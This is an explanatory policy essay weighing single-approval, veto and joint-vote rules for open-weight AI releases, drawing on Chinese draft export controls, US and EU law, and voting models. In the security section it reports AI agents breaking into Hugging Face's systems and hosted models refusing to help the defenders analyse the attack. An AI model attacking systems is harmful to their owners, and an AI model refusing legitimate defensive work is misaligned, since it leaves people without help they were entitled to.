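# Who Should Approve Open-Weight AI Releases: One Country for All, Any Country's Veto, or a Joint Body

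## Who decides today whether a model's weights are published?

Once trained, an AI model like those behind ChatGPT or DeepSeek is a very large file of numbers. These numbers, called weights or parameters, determine how the model turns an input into an output, and finding them takes an enormous amount of computing. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and let customers use the model over the internet, or it can publish the file so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is called an open-weight release. Many people call this "open source", but most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses the narrower term "open-weight" instead.

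Governments disagree about how capable a model can be before publishing its weights is too dangerous, and a release in one country takes effect in all of them. States could agree to let any one of them approve a release for all, to let any one of them block it, or to have a joint body decide by vote. As of early December 2026, no group of states appears to have adopted any of these rules for AI, so we can judge how they would work only by analogy with fields where states have tried them: medicines, genetically modified crops, export controls, whaling and the UN Security Council.

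### A release is final, and it reaches every country

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it, limit or cut off a user, tighten the safeguards, investigate abuse and, as a last resort, switch the model off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives roughly this list to show which controls are lost when someone downloads the model, since none of them works on a copy on someone else's machine. The holder of the copy can train it further on new data (fine-tuning), remove the safety behaviour, compress the model to run on cheaper hardware, connect it to tools that let it act on its own, and pass the result on, all without the developer's permission or knowledge.

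Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model after its weights are published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a collaboration of more than 100 independent experts and 30 countries, describes this as a significant barrier to casual misusers. More determined people can find a copy that somebody stored or uploaded elsewhere. Users can also ignore later fixes and keep running the old version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025. Licence terms do not reliably prevent misuse either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's open models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it.

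A developer can delay publishing a model's weights, but it cannot withdraw them once they are published. Zhang (2026) concludes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that any checks have to happen before release.

Borders do almost nothing to contain published model weights. A state can inspect a medicine or a machine tool at customs and turn it away, but a file on a public website is available everywhere at once. A government that objects can order local sites to remove the file and punish people who use it, but it cannot keep the file from a determined person at home, and a domestic ban does not stop someone abroad from using the model to attack its networks. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that if one country draws its safety line badly, a model that clears the line spreads worldwide.

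The benefits of open models cross borders just as easily, and any rule for deciding on releases has to count them. People can run an open model privately on their own machines, adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, reproduce each other's research and audit the model independently. They also depend less on a handful of providers. A state that blocks a release denies these benefits to foreigners as well as to its own citizens.

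### China: registration now, licences in draft

China comes closest to having its government decide on individual releases. It is also the country that matters most, because Chinese developers have become particularly important suppliers of open-weight models. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The ministries invited comments on the proposal until 15 November. The announcement also requires exporters, with immediate effect, to register any export of the listed technologies until the revised catalogue comes into force.

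The draft would require a licence for exporting the core technology of a large model, which includes the weights, the source code and the architecture. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, sets out the three tests, any one of which is enough:

- The developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train the model. On ChinaTalk's reading of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, no Chinese model released by 20 October had crossed this line. The largest stood at roughly 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the way there.
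- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.
- The model ranks in the global top ten on public evaluations, whether for overall performance, a specialised skill, volume of use, safety or training efficiency.

The compute test thus applies to no developer for now, and a developer could avoid the parameter test by designing a slightly smaller model. The ranking test would in practice leave the ministry a good deal of discretion, because the draft names no ranking body, existing rankings often disagree, and a high place on one narrow list could suffice.

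China's draft controls would affect open-weight releases less than the thresholds suggest, if the ministry keeps its word. Technology that is already public falls outside the controls. For models on the licence list, the ministry promises automatic licensing when the purpose is to open-source them, and such exports can "proceed upon registration", according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. But the automatic route covers only restricted technologies, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). It excludes prohibited ones, which include certain AI systems for generating malicious code and large models trained on what China classes as "core data". Nobody outside the ministry knows yet how automatic the licensing will be, a complaint Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute made to the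 *South China Morning Post*, as Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

The ministry has considered stronger controls. CNAS cites a July Reuters report that the ministry had convened Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, with options that went as far as barring public release. The October draft is much milder, but it would create a legal means of refusing licences, and a government that grants them automatically this year could stop next year without passing a new law. ChinaTalk also notes that because published weights escape the controls, the draft gives a company with a large model nearly ready a reason to publish before the rules become final.

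The registration duty is already in force, but its application to open-weight releases is unclear. Announcement 48 lists four triggers: transferring ownership of a technology abroad, licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, passing ownership or control of Chinese technology to a foreign party, and any other case that the ministry specifies. Uploading weights to a public website does not obviously fit any of these. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (JT&N), gives the licensing of model weights as an example of the licensing trigger. The registration form also has a field for exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. In late November, Akin considered the range of activities that exporters must register still unsettled.

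The one reported case dates from 22 October, when a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, had gone through the new procedure. The Business Times presented this as an approval in its headline, *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). The Chinese wording, which ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reproduces, is weaker. It states that the companies had completed registration, open-sourcing and overseas licensing. JT&N's lawyers stress that registration is different from an export licence and serves to inform the ministry and guard against risks. The case therefore shows that two companies filed and then published, but not that an official examined the models and judged them safe. The evidence is also a single post from an account with an interest in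 calming the industry.

No final version of the catalogue seems to have appeared by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, says the final scope is still to come, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still calls the amendment proposed. These notes are not strong evidence, since the second describes the consultation in the present tense more than two weeks after it closed and may have been drafted earlier. But a final catalogue would have been significant news, and the law firms that follow the subject for their clients had not reported one.

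### The United States: voluntary tests that skip open models

No American authority has to approve a release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order outlining a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. According to *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, White House officials told the leading American companies on 4 August that open-weight models from their Chinese rivals would not be subject to the testing. The story also describes this as an exemption for open-weight models in general. It relies on unnamed sources, and the government had not published the framework and might never do so, so the exemption's exact scope is impossible to check.

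Officials and companies disagreed about the decision. Some officials had considered restricting open models, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Nvidia and other companies objected to restrictions, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, argued that a regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours.

Washington still has some power over its own developers. On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 model, as Shivam recounts. Anthropic could comply after release because it hosts the model itself. The same directive would have very little effect on a company that had already published its weights. The United States once had an export rule for model weights, as part of the "AI Diffusion" rule of January 2025, with the same 10^26 threshold that China now proposes. According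 to ChinaTalk, the government rescinded the rule that May.

### The European Union: wide powers, mostly after the fact

Of the three, the European Union has the most formal law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the 2024 AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information from developers, evaluate their models, fine them, and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. These powers also cover foreign developers who offer their models in Europe. The Act exempts open-source developers from some of its paperwork unless their model is classed as posing systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of China's proposed threshold. Developers of these models must notify the Commission, assess the risks and reduce them.

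The Act does not require a licence, so a developer that has met its duties can publish without approval from Brussels. That leaves the powers of withdrawal and recall, which work well against a hosted service but badly against a published file, because the developer can delete its own copy but not the copies others hold. Özcan and colleagues explain that the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act emphasises safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users because open models are so difficult to monitor after release.

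### In effect, one state's silence binds everyone

Under these arrangements, the developer decides whether to publish. The government of the country where it is based may be able to stop it through a licence requirement or a direct order, if it acts in time. If that government does not object, anyone in the world can download the model. When DeepSeek and MiniMax registered in October, the only authority in the procedure was Chinese, although people in India, Brazil and Germany could download the models.

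The current arrangement closely resembles a system in which one country's approval counts for all, but it lacks most of what would make such a system defensible. A developer can publish a model's weights as long as its home state doesn't object, so there may be no examination whose quality other states could judge. Those states never agreed to accept the home state's decision, and they have no right to see its evidence, no common standard to hold it to and no procedure for disputing the result. In a July 2025 survey of the field, Özcan and colleagues found no common standard among the companies either. One developer could freely publish, after minimal evaluation, the kind of model that another considered too dangerous to release.

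A home state's refusal also affects other countries. If Beijing denied a licence for a Chinese model, Indian companies that wanted it would go without, whatever the Indian government thought. But the refusal covers only that model. If developers in four countries are close to the same level of capability and three governments refuse, the capability still becomes public when the fourth lets its developer publish. The home state therefore decides whether a particular model is published, but the most permissive government among those that host a competent developer decides whether that level of capability becomes public, and the other governments' refusals only delay it.

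Developers could in principle exploit this by moving abroad, which the draft Chinese rules partly address. Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, had moved from China to Singapore when Meta signed a deal to buy it in December 2025, and Chinese authorities forced the parties to undo the purchase. ChinaTalk interprets the draft's registration trigger on foreign ownership and control as a response to that case, meant to stop companies from escaping Chinese jurisdiction by relocating. The trigger protects China's control over Chinese technology but gives other states no say.

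### What governments have agreed among themselves

Three sets of international talks in 2026 came near the subject, and none gives any body power over a release.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to open a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Before the leaders met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. That exchange, if it took place, would have been the part of the talks closest to release decisions, but it would still have left each government to decide about its own developers. On 20 November, Bessent instead announced that both presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions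 that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 member economies include the United States and China, has addressed open models directly. The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) describes a joint statement of 23 July that backs open-source AI with "strong security assurance". The phrase is broad enough to suit both governments that want nearly every model published and those that want models tested first. The article mentions no definition of adequate assurance and no one who would check it.

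Twenty-nine states founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), an intergovernmental body, in Shanghai on 16 July. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) lists its functions as coordinating rules on how to classify the risks of large models, setting transparency standards, funding training and computing in developing countries, and working together against deepfakes and cross-border AI attacks. The list includes no power to approve or block a model, and it is unlikely to understate WAICO's role because it comes from a Chinese research institute that favours the organisation. A shared risk classification could become the basis for such a power, since states that classify models the same way could later attach the same consequences to each class. Members do gain easier access to Chinese technology, because China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM)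 promises to ease exports they need for capacity building, technology sharing or joint rule-making, but China still makes those decisions and they cover only its own technology.

### Three rules that states could adopt instead

Suppose that *n* member states sign an agreement that bars developers in their territory from publishing a model above some level of capability without clearance. A release needs a threshold of *k* yes votes, and the rules differ in the value of *k*.

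- Under single-approval recognition, *k* = 1, and one member's approval counts as approval by all. Its obvious weakness is that developers will take their models to whichever member is likeliest to say yes, a practice known as regulator shopping.
- Under an any-member veto, *k* = *n*, and one refusal blocks the release. Its obvious weakness is that a single member can stop something that all the others want, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the model.
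- Under joint decision, a common body decides by a fixed number or share of votes, with *k* somewhere between these extremes. Its obvious weakness is that the members must first agree on who votes and how many votes are enough, and then get the outvoted to comply.

An agreement needs a default outcome as well as a threshold, because some members may not vote. The default is what happens to the release if the members reach no decision. If six of ten members vote yes, three stay silent and one votes no, the release goes ahead with *k* = 1 and is blocked under a veto. With a joint decision at *k* = 7, the release fails if the agreement treats silence as refusal, because there are only six yes votes. It passes if silence counts as consent, because there are then nine. If the one opponent also stays silent, the model is blocked under the veto rule if silence means refusal and published if silence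 means consent, even though no member has changed its mind in favour.

In the United States and the European Union today, a developer can publish a model's weights unless a government intervenes. China's draft would reverse this default for models above its three thresholds, then largely restore it through automatic licences. If a release is blocked because the members have not acted, they can still take up the case the next month, but once the weights are published they can no longer decide whether to release them.

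## Which mistakes does each rule make?

In this section, a model is dangerous if its release would do more harm than good, and safe if its release would do more good than harm. A regulator can mistakenly approve a dangerous model (a false approval) or block a safe one (a false refusal). If an agreement requires more yes votes, its members will make fewer false approvals and more false refusals. The best number of votes depends on how often regulators make mistakes, how common dangerous models are and how bad each mistake is.

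*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) analyses this trade-off for organisations that choose which projects to take on. It compares hierarchies, where every level must approve a project, with polyarchies, where any one unit can approve it alone. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees, which accept a project if at least *k* of their *n* members approve. Single-approval recognition works like a polyarchy, an any-member veto like a hierarchy, and joint decision like a committee.

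### Five regulators, one model

Sah and Stiglitz assume that all members want the same thing and differ only in their errors. Each member examines the project and reports a yes or a no, without passing on its evidence. If each member approves with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least *k* of them approve is

$$h(k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{j} (1-p)^{n-j}$$

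where each term of the sum is the chance that exactly *j* members say yes.

Suppose five regulators decide independently, and each approves a dangerous model with probability 0.1 and a safe one with probability 0.8. These figures are invented, because no licensing regime for open-weight models exists whose errors could be measured. Under single-approval recognition, a dangerous model is blocked only if all five regulators refuse it. This happens with probability 0.9^5, or 59%, so 41% of dangerous models are released. Under a veto, a safe model needs all five approvals, which it gets with probability 0.8^5, or 33%, so 67% of safe models are blocked. The binomial formula gives the error rates for rules that require two, three or four approvals.

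| Yes votes needed, out of five | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (single approval) | 41% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 74% |
| 5 (any-member veto) | 0.001% | 33% |

The first few required yes votes provide most of the safety. Requiring two instead of one cuts false approvals to a fifth and blocks fewer than one additional safe model in 100. Requiring five instead of four removes false approvals that had already fallen to about 1 in 2,200, but blocks another 41 of every 100 safe models.

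Both extreme rules get worse as more countries join. If one approval is enough, 65% of dangerous models pass with ten such regulators and 88% with twenty. If any regulator can veto, the share of safe models that pass falls to 11% with ten and about 1% with twenty. Requiring five approvals out of ten lets through 0.16% of dangerous models and 99.4% of safe ones, and both figures are better than with three out of five.

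Single approval is lenient mainly because a developer can try again. In Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, a project goes to one unit and moves to another only if the first rejects it. With the figures above, a safe model would go to 1.25 regulators on average and a dangerous one to 4.1. If a lottery instead picked one regulator whose decision bound everyone, only 10% of dangerous models would pass. This calculation leaves out regulator shopping, because it assumes that all five regulators are equally strict and that the developer doesn't know whom to ask first.

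### The unilateralist's curse

Single approval can go wrong even when regulators are careful and unselfish. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty countries that can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate aerosols. Nineteen judge that this would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and sprays, cooling the whole planet. Every government acts for the common good, yet the most optimistic one determines the outcome.

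The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the item. Bostrom and colleagues give each agent an estimate of the initiative's value, equal to the true value plus a random error that averages zero. If the true value is −1 and the error has a standard deviation of 1, a single agent mistakes the initiative for a good one 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent makes this mistake is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. As agents join, the average of their estimates gets more accurate, but the highest estimate, which determines whether anyone acts, drifts further above the true value.

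The table gives every dangerous model the same 0.1 chance of approval by each regulator, but in this version the chance depends on how harmful the model is. With five agents, an initiative worth −0.5 goes ahead 84% of the time and one worth −3 only 0.7% of the time. So if regulators' tests are reasonably accurate, single approval mostly lets out models that do mild harm. This is less reassuring if the errors are large compared with the harm, as they might be when the danger lies in a capability that nobody thought to test for.

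The curse is reversed when any one agent can block an initiative, so good initiatives fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld would have released if every object in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused. With five agents, an initiative worth +1 fails 58% of the time under a veto, just as one worth −1 goes ahead 58% of the time when any agent can act alone. If three votes out of five decide, the +1 initiative fails only 3% of the time and the −1 initiative passes only 3% of the time.

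Bostrom and colleagues point out that deferring to national law doesn't remove the unilateralist's curse when the effects are international, because the curse reappears between governments. This happens today with open-weight releases.

Members could also correct for the unilateralist's curse without voting together. Under single approval, a member's yes matters only if all the others would refuse, so each member should approve only models that look clearly beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, each of two agents should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate exceeds 1. But a member that raises its bar for approval alone achieves little, since developers can go to one that hasn't.

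### How many votes are enough?

The best threshold depends on one number, which Sah and Stiglitz call β. It is the odds, before any examination, that a model is dangerous, multiplied by the ratio of the harm from releasing a dangerous model to the benefit from releasing a safe one. If one model in ten is dangerous, the odds are 1 to 9. If releasing a dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good, β is 100/9, or about 11. At β = 1, the expected harm from releasing every model unexamined would equal the expected benefit.

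Raising the threshold from *k* to *k* + 1 affects only the models that get exactly *k* yes votes, so the members need to know whether such a model is worth releasing. In the example, a safe model is eight times as likely as a dangerous one to win a regulator's yes (0.8 against 0.1), so each yes divides the odds of danger by 8. Each no multiplies them by 4.5 (0.9 against 0.2). A model with exactly *k* yes votes is worth releasing if β, after all these adjustments, is still below 1. If *p*₁ is the chance that a regulator approves a safe model and *p*₂ the chance that it approves a dangerous one, the condition is

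$$\beta < \left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_2}\right)^{n-k}$$

and the best threshold is the smallest *k* that satisfies it. With the five regulators, the right-hand side is 8^*k* divided by 4.5^(5−*k*), which gives these ranges:

| β | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| below 0.0005 | release without review |
| 0.0005 to 0.02 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.02 to 0.7 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.7 to 25 | 3 of 5 |
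| 25 to 910 | 4 of 5 |
| 910 to 32,768 | 5 of 5 |
| above 32,768 | refuse, whatever the vote |

The last case follows from the same inequality, since above 32,768 even five yes votes are too little evidence to justify approval. Sah and Stiglitz exclude this case by assuming that some threshold makes the committee worth having.

At β = 11, requiring three of five votes gives the best result, a gain of 0.76 per model submitted, where 1 is the benefit from one safe release. Perfect regulators would gain 0.90. Letting any country veto a release gains only 0.29, and letting any one country approve it loses 3.2, which is far worse than refusing every model.

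Single approval and a veto are each the best rule under some conditions. If one model in a thousand is dangerous, single approval is best as long as the harm from a dangerous release is less than about 19 times the benefit from a safe one. That might be true of models well behind the best public ones. If one model in ten is dangerous, a veto is best when the harm is between about 8,000 and 295,000 times the benefit, which might be true of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. An agreement could therefore set different thresholds for different classes of model.

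Members don't need precise estimates to agree on a threshold, because the top of each range is 36 times the bottom (8 × 4.5). Two governments whose estimates of the harm differ tenfold could still want the same number of votes. But members do need to know how accurate their regulators are. If each regulator approved 30% of dangerous models instead of 10%, a veto would be best only for β between 14 and 135, and above 135 the members should refuse every model.

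A release is permanent, which also affects how many votes a rule should require. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argue that some highly capable models will be too risky to open "at least initially" and may become safe to open later, as society gets better at coping with them. If members can reconsider a refusal, blocking a safe model loses only the benefits it would have brought in the meantime. This smaller benefit makes β larger, so more votes are needed. But each reconsideration also gives a dangerous model another chance to be approved. Under three of five, a dangerous model that went through five independent reviews would pass at least one 4.2% of the time, against 0.86% for a single review.

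### Regulators who refuse too readily

Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own argument. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, though most people with the same clearance presumably thought he shouldn't. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against Bostrom and colleagues. In their paper, they answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. They add that the curse could have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority.

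That reply also applies to regulators. An official who approves a model that later causes harm will probably get more blame than one who blocks a model that would have been useful, so regulators may refuse too much. Suppose that each of the five approves only 30% of safe models and 1% of dangerous ones. Single approval would then let out 83% of safe models and 4.9% of dangerous ones, and it would be the best rule for β up to 7.5, up from 0.02 before. At β = 11, the best threshold would be two votes. The case for a low threshold is therefore strongest when regulators are timid, and it needs evidence that they are. Later refusals by an AI regulator might provide some, but a country that has never run such a review can't tell whether its officials would refuse too much or approve too much.

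### Errors that regulators share

The calculations so far assume that the regulators' errors are independent, which is probably the assumption least likely to hold. If all five rely on the same evaluation, for example one supplied by the developer or the largest member, they will all approve a model or all reject it. Every threshold then releases 10% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones, so a veto gives no more protection than a single regulator would.

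Partial dependence does almost as much damage to the veto. Suppose that the regulators use a single shared evaluation for half of all models and examine the other half independently. A veto then lets out 5.0% of dangerous models instead of 0.001%, because nothing corrects the shared evaluation when it is wrong. Three votes of five let out 5.4%. The veto still blocks many more safe models, since only 56% pass, against 87% under three of five. In this case neither extreme rule is best for any value of β:

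- Below about 0.11, the members should release everything.
- Up to 0.7, they should require two votes.
- Up to 16, they should require three.
- Above 16, they should refuse everything.

A harm great enough to justify a veto among independent regulators would here justify not releasing at all.

Bostrom and colleagues also caution that majority voting reduces bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. Cooperation between regulators can make their biases less independent. If Washington and Beijing exchange testing methods, as American officials suggested before the presidents' November meeting, each might test better, but both would also be more likely to miss the same things. Members that want the benefits of several votes would have to pay for several separately designed evaluations. Sah and Stiglitz treat this cost as the real limit on a committee, because if evaluations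 were free and independent, it could reach perfect decisions by adding members.

### Members who vote with the rule in mind

The analysis so far assumes that each member votes as its own tests indicate, but a veto gives members a reason not to. A member's refusal changes the outcome only if the other four all approve, since otherwise another member blocks the release anyway. A member whose tests came out badly might therefore reason that its vote matters only when four colleagues have found the model safe, in which case its own result is probably wrong. At β = 11 this reasoning is sound if the other four vote honestly, because four yes votes against one no justify release for β up to 910. But if all the members reason this way, their yes votes are much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

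*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models juries whose members vote strategically. Under a unanimity rule, such juries can often convict innocent defendants and acquit guilty ones, and the probability of convicting an innocent defendant may even rise with the size of the jury, although people usually defend the rule as a protection for the innocent. A release under a veto corresponds to a conviction because it is the grave step that needs everyone's vote.

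If the five regulators all reason in the same way and β = 11, a member with a bad test result approves anyway about 24% of the time in equilibrium. Under the veto, they then approve 0.33% of dangerous models, about 330 times the share under honest voting, and 44% of safe ones. The share of dangerous models approved rises to 0.50% with ten members and 0.58% with twenty, so adding members makes the veto less safe. A ten-member body that requires five votes and votes honestly approves fewer dangerous models and blocks fewer safe ones than the ten-member veto.

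If the members share a goal, strategic voting does not make the veto worse overall. On the scale used above, the five strategic members gain 0.36 per model, compared with 0.29 for five honest ones, because they block fewer safe models. But strategic voting removes the near certainty that no dangerous model gets through, which is usually the reason for wanting a veto.

At the best threshold, members have no reason to vote against their own test results. Suppose that three of five votes are needed, β is 11, and a member with a bad test result holds the deciding vote. Two of the other four members must have approved, so only two of the five results are favourable. That is too few to justify release, and the member should refuse, as its own result suggests. Sah and Stiglitz also considered strategic members and concluded that they would vote honestly at any threshold, provided that each is more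 likely than not to judge a project correctly. But they let a member choose only between following its evidence and voting against it. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's result depends on a third option, voting yes whatever the evidence.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested whether people vote this way by putting groups of three and six in a jury-like situation. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But the groups' decisions departed from the theory, so the experiment supports its account of how individuals vote more than its forecast of bad verdicts.

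Discussion before the vote could also help. If members share all their test results and agree about the harms and benefits, they should reach the same conclusion whatever the threshold. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* extends the jury models to include communication and mistrials. Feddersen was less hopeful, saying in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". Governments may also withhold detailed results about dangerous capabilities because they are secret.

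A government whose own tests found a serious danger seems unlikely to approve the model because of a theorem about deciding votes. It is easier to imagine a small member with limited staff approving a model on the assumption that someone else will object if there is a problem, which would have the same effect on the veto. Members may also cast a veto for reasons unrelated to the model, which these calculations leave out.

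### A refusal can also cost security

False refusals can harm security as well as convenience and business, as Commey (2026) shows in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. Keeping weights private delays each group of would-be users only until they find a substitute, such as stolen weights, a copy trained on a hosted model's outputs, access bought through an intermediary or a comparable foreign release. A state agency or a large criminal group has more of these options than a volunteer who maintains widely used software. If adversaries find substitutes first, the restriction delays defenders more than adversaries.

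In Commey's model each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so that its average wait is 1/λ years. The value today of the group's access under restriction, with future years discounted at a rate ρ, is

$$A = \frac{\lambda}{\rho(\lambda + \rho)}$$

Discounted years of access rise with the access rate λ, so adversaries gain an advantage exactly when their λ is higher than the defenders'. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries (an average wait of 1.05 years) and 0.70 for defenders (1.43 years). With his discount rate of 0.35, the adversaries' advantage is about 0.18 discounted years, or nine to ten weeks of access. That could matter a great deal in a race to patch a vulnerability but very little otherwise.

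Who gains more from release depends on how quickly each side can find a substitute. After one year of restriction, at these rates, an adversary would have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and a defender a 50% chance, so publishing the weights would newly equip more defenders than adversaries. Adversaries gain more if defenders find substitutes faster than they do. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders. Opportunistic attackers, who have neither the skill nor the money to find a substitute, gain almost the full capability whatever the other rates are. Commey therefore does not conclude that fast substitution justifies release. Heavy opportunistic misuse, or a large enough loss from being unable to recall the weights, can make restriction better even if sophisticated adversaries get a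 substitute immediately.

Commey then compares four policies: hosted access only, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards are best in 43.6%, early access for defenders in 31.3%, hosted access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Hosted access, for example, is best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. The effect of opportunistic misuse is more informative, with hosted access best in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest.

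Instead of only approving or refusing a release, a regulator could delay it and give chosen defenders early access. The delay protects people only if those defenders deploy their fixes before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights are released. In Commey's example, defenders take two years on average, adversaries take three months, and the weights are released after one year. The defenders deploy their fixes in time in only 11% of cases.

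Restrictions can hamper defenders. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's response team tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models. The models refused, which Hugging Face attributed to safeguards that treated the attack material as offensive. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself, which also kept the evidence in-house. Commey cautions that nobody has compared GLM 5.2 with the hosted models under the same conditions, and that a defender could hold a vetted private copy of a model without anyone publishing it.

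Nobody has measured the substitution rates this analysis depends on. Commey cites evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in 2025. Substitutes therefore appear quickly, but a hostile agency may get one sooner by theft, and a hospital may need much longer to start using one.

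A regulator can account for Commey's argument by adjusting β. If sophisticated adversaries will soon have the capability anyway, approving a dangerous model does less additional harm. If defenders lack substitutes, approving a safe one does more good. Both changes lower β, and with it the number of votes needed. If one model in ten is dangerous and the harm is 10,000 times the benefit, β is 1,111 and the five regulators should require unanimity. If adversaries' access to substitutes cuts the harm to a tenth and defenders' lack of them doubles the benefit, β falls to 56 and four votes are enough. Because each vote corresponds to a factor of 36, this twentyfold change lowers the threshold by only one vote, but safe models would then pass 74% of the time instead of 33%.

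## How does EU drug approval let one country decide for others?

Since the 1990s, the European Union has used a version of single-approval recognition for medicines. One country assesses a medicine, and every other country where the company wants to sell it must accept the result unless it can identify a serious risk to public health. The members in the calculations above had no right to object to each other's approvals, so the European procedure helps show how much that right matters.

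The EU does not use this procedure for its riskiest products. *An analysis of marketing authorisation applications* (Ebbers, Langedijk and colleagues, 2015) covers all 10,392 applications that completed it between 2006 and 2013. Of these, 78% were for generics, which are copies of medicines already on the market, and only 6% came with a full dossier. Companies must take new active substances against cancer, HIV or diabetes, and all biological medicines, to a joint EU procedure instead. A false approval under single-approval recognition therefore usually concerns a copy of a substance that doctors have prescribed for years. That corresponds to a low β, where single approval did best.

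### One country assesses and the others recognise

The rules are in *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001). In its wording of January 2007, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The company sends an identical dossier to every country where it wants to sell the medicine. It asks one of them to act as the reference member state, and the others become the concerned member states. The company chooses all of them.
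2. The reference state writes an assessment report. If the medicine already has an authorisation in an EU country, the procedure is called mutual recognition, and the reference state has 90 days to prepare or update the report. If it has none, the procedure is called decentralised, and the reference state has 120 days to prepare a draft.
3. The concerned states have 90 days to approve the report, the product information for doctors, the labelling and the patient leaflet.
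4. Each country issues its own national authorisation within 30 days.

Without an objection, this takes up to 210 days under mutual recognition and 240 under the decentralised procedure.

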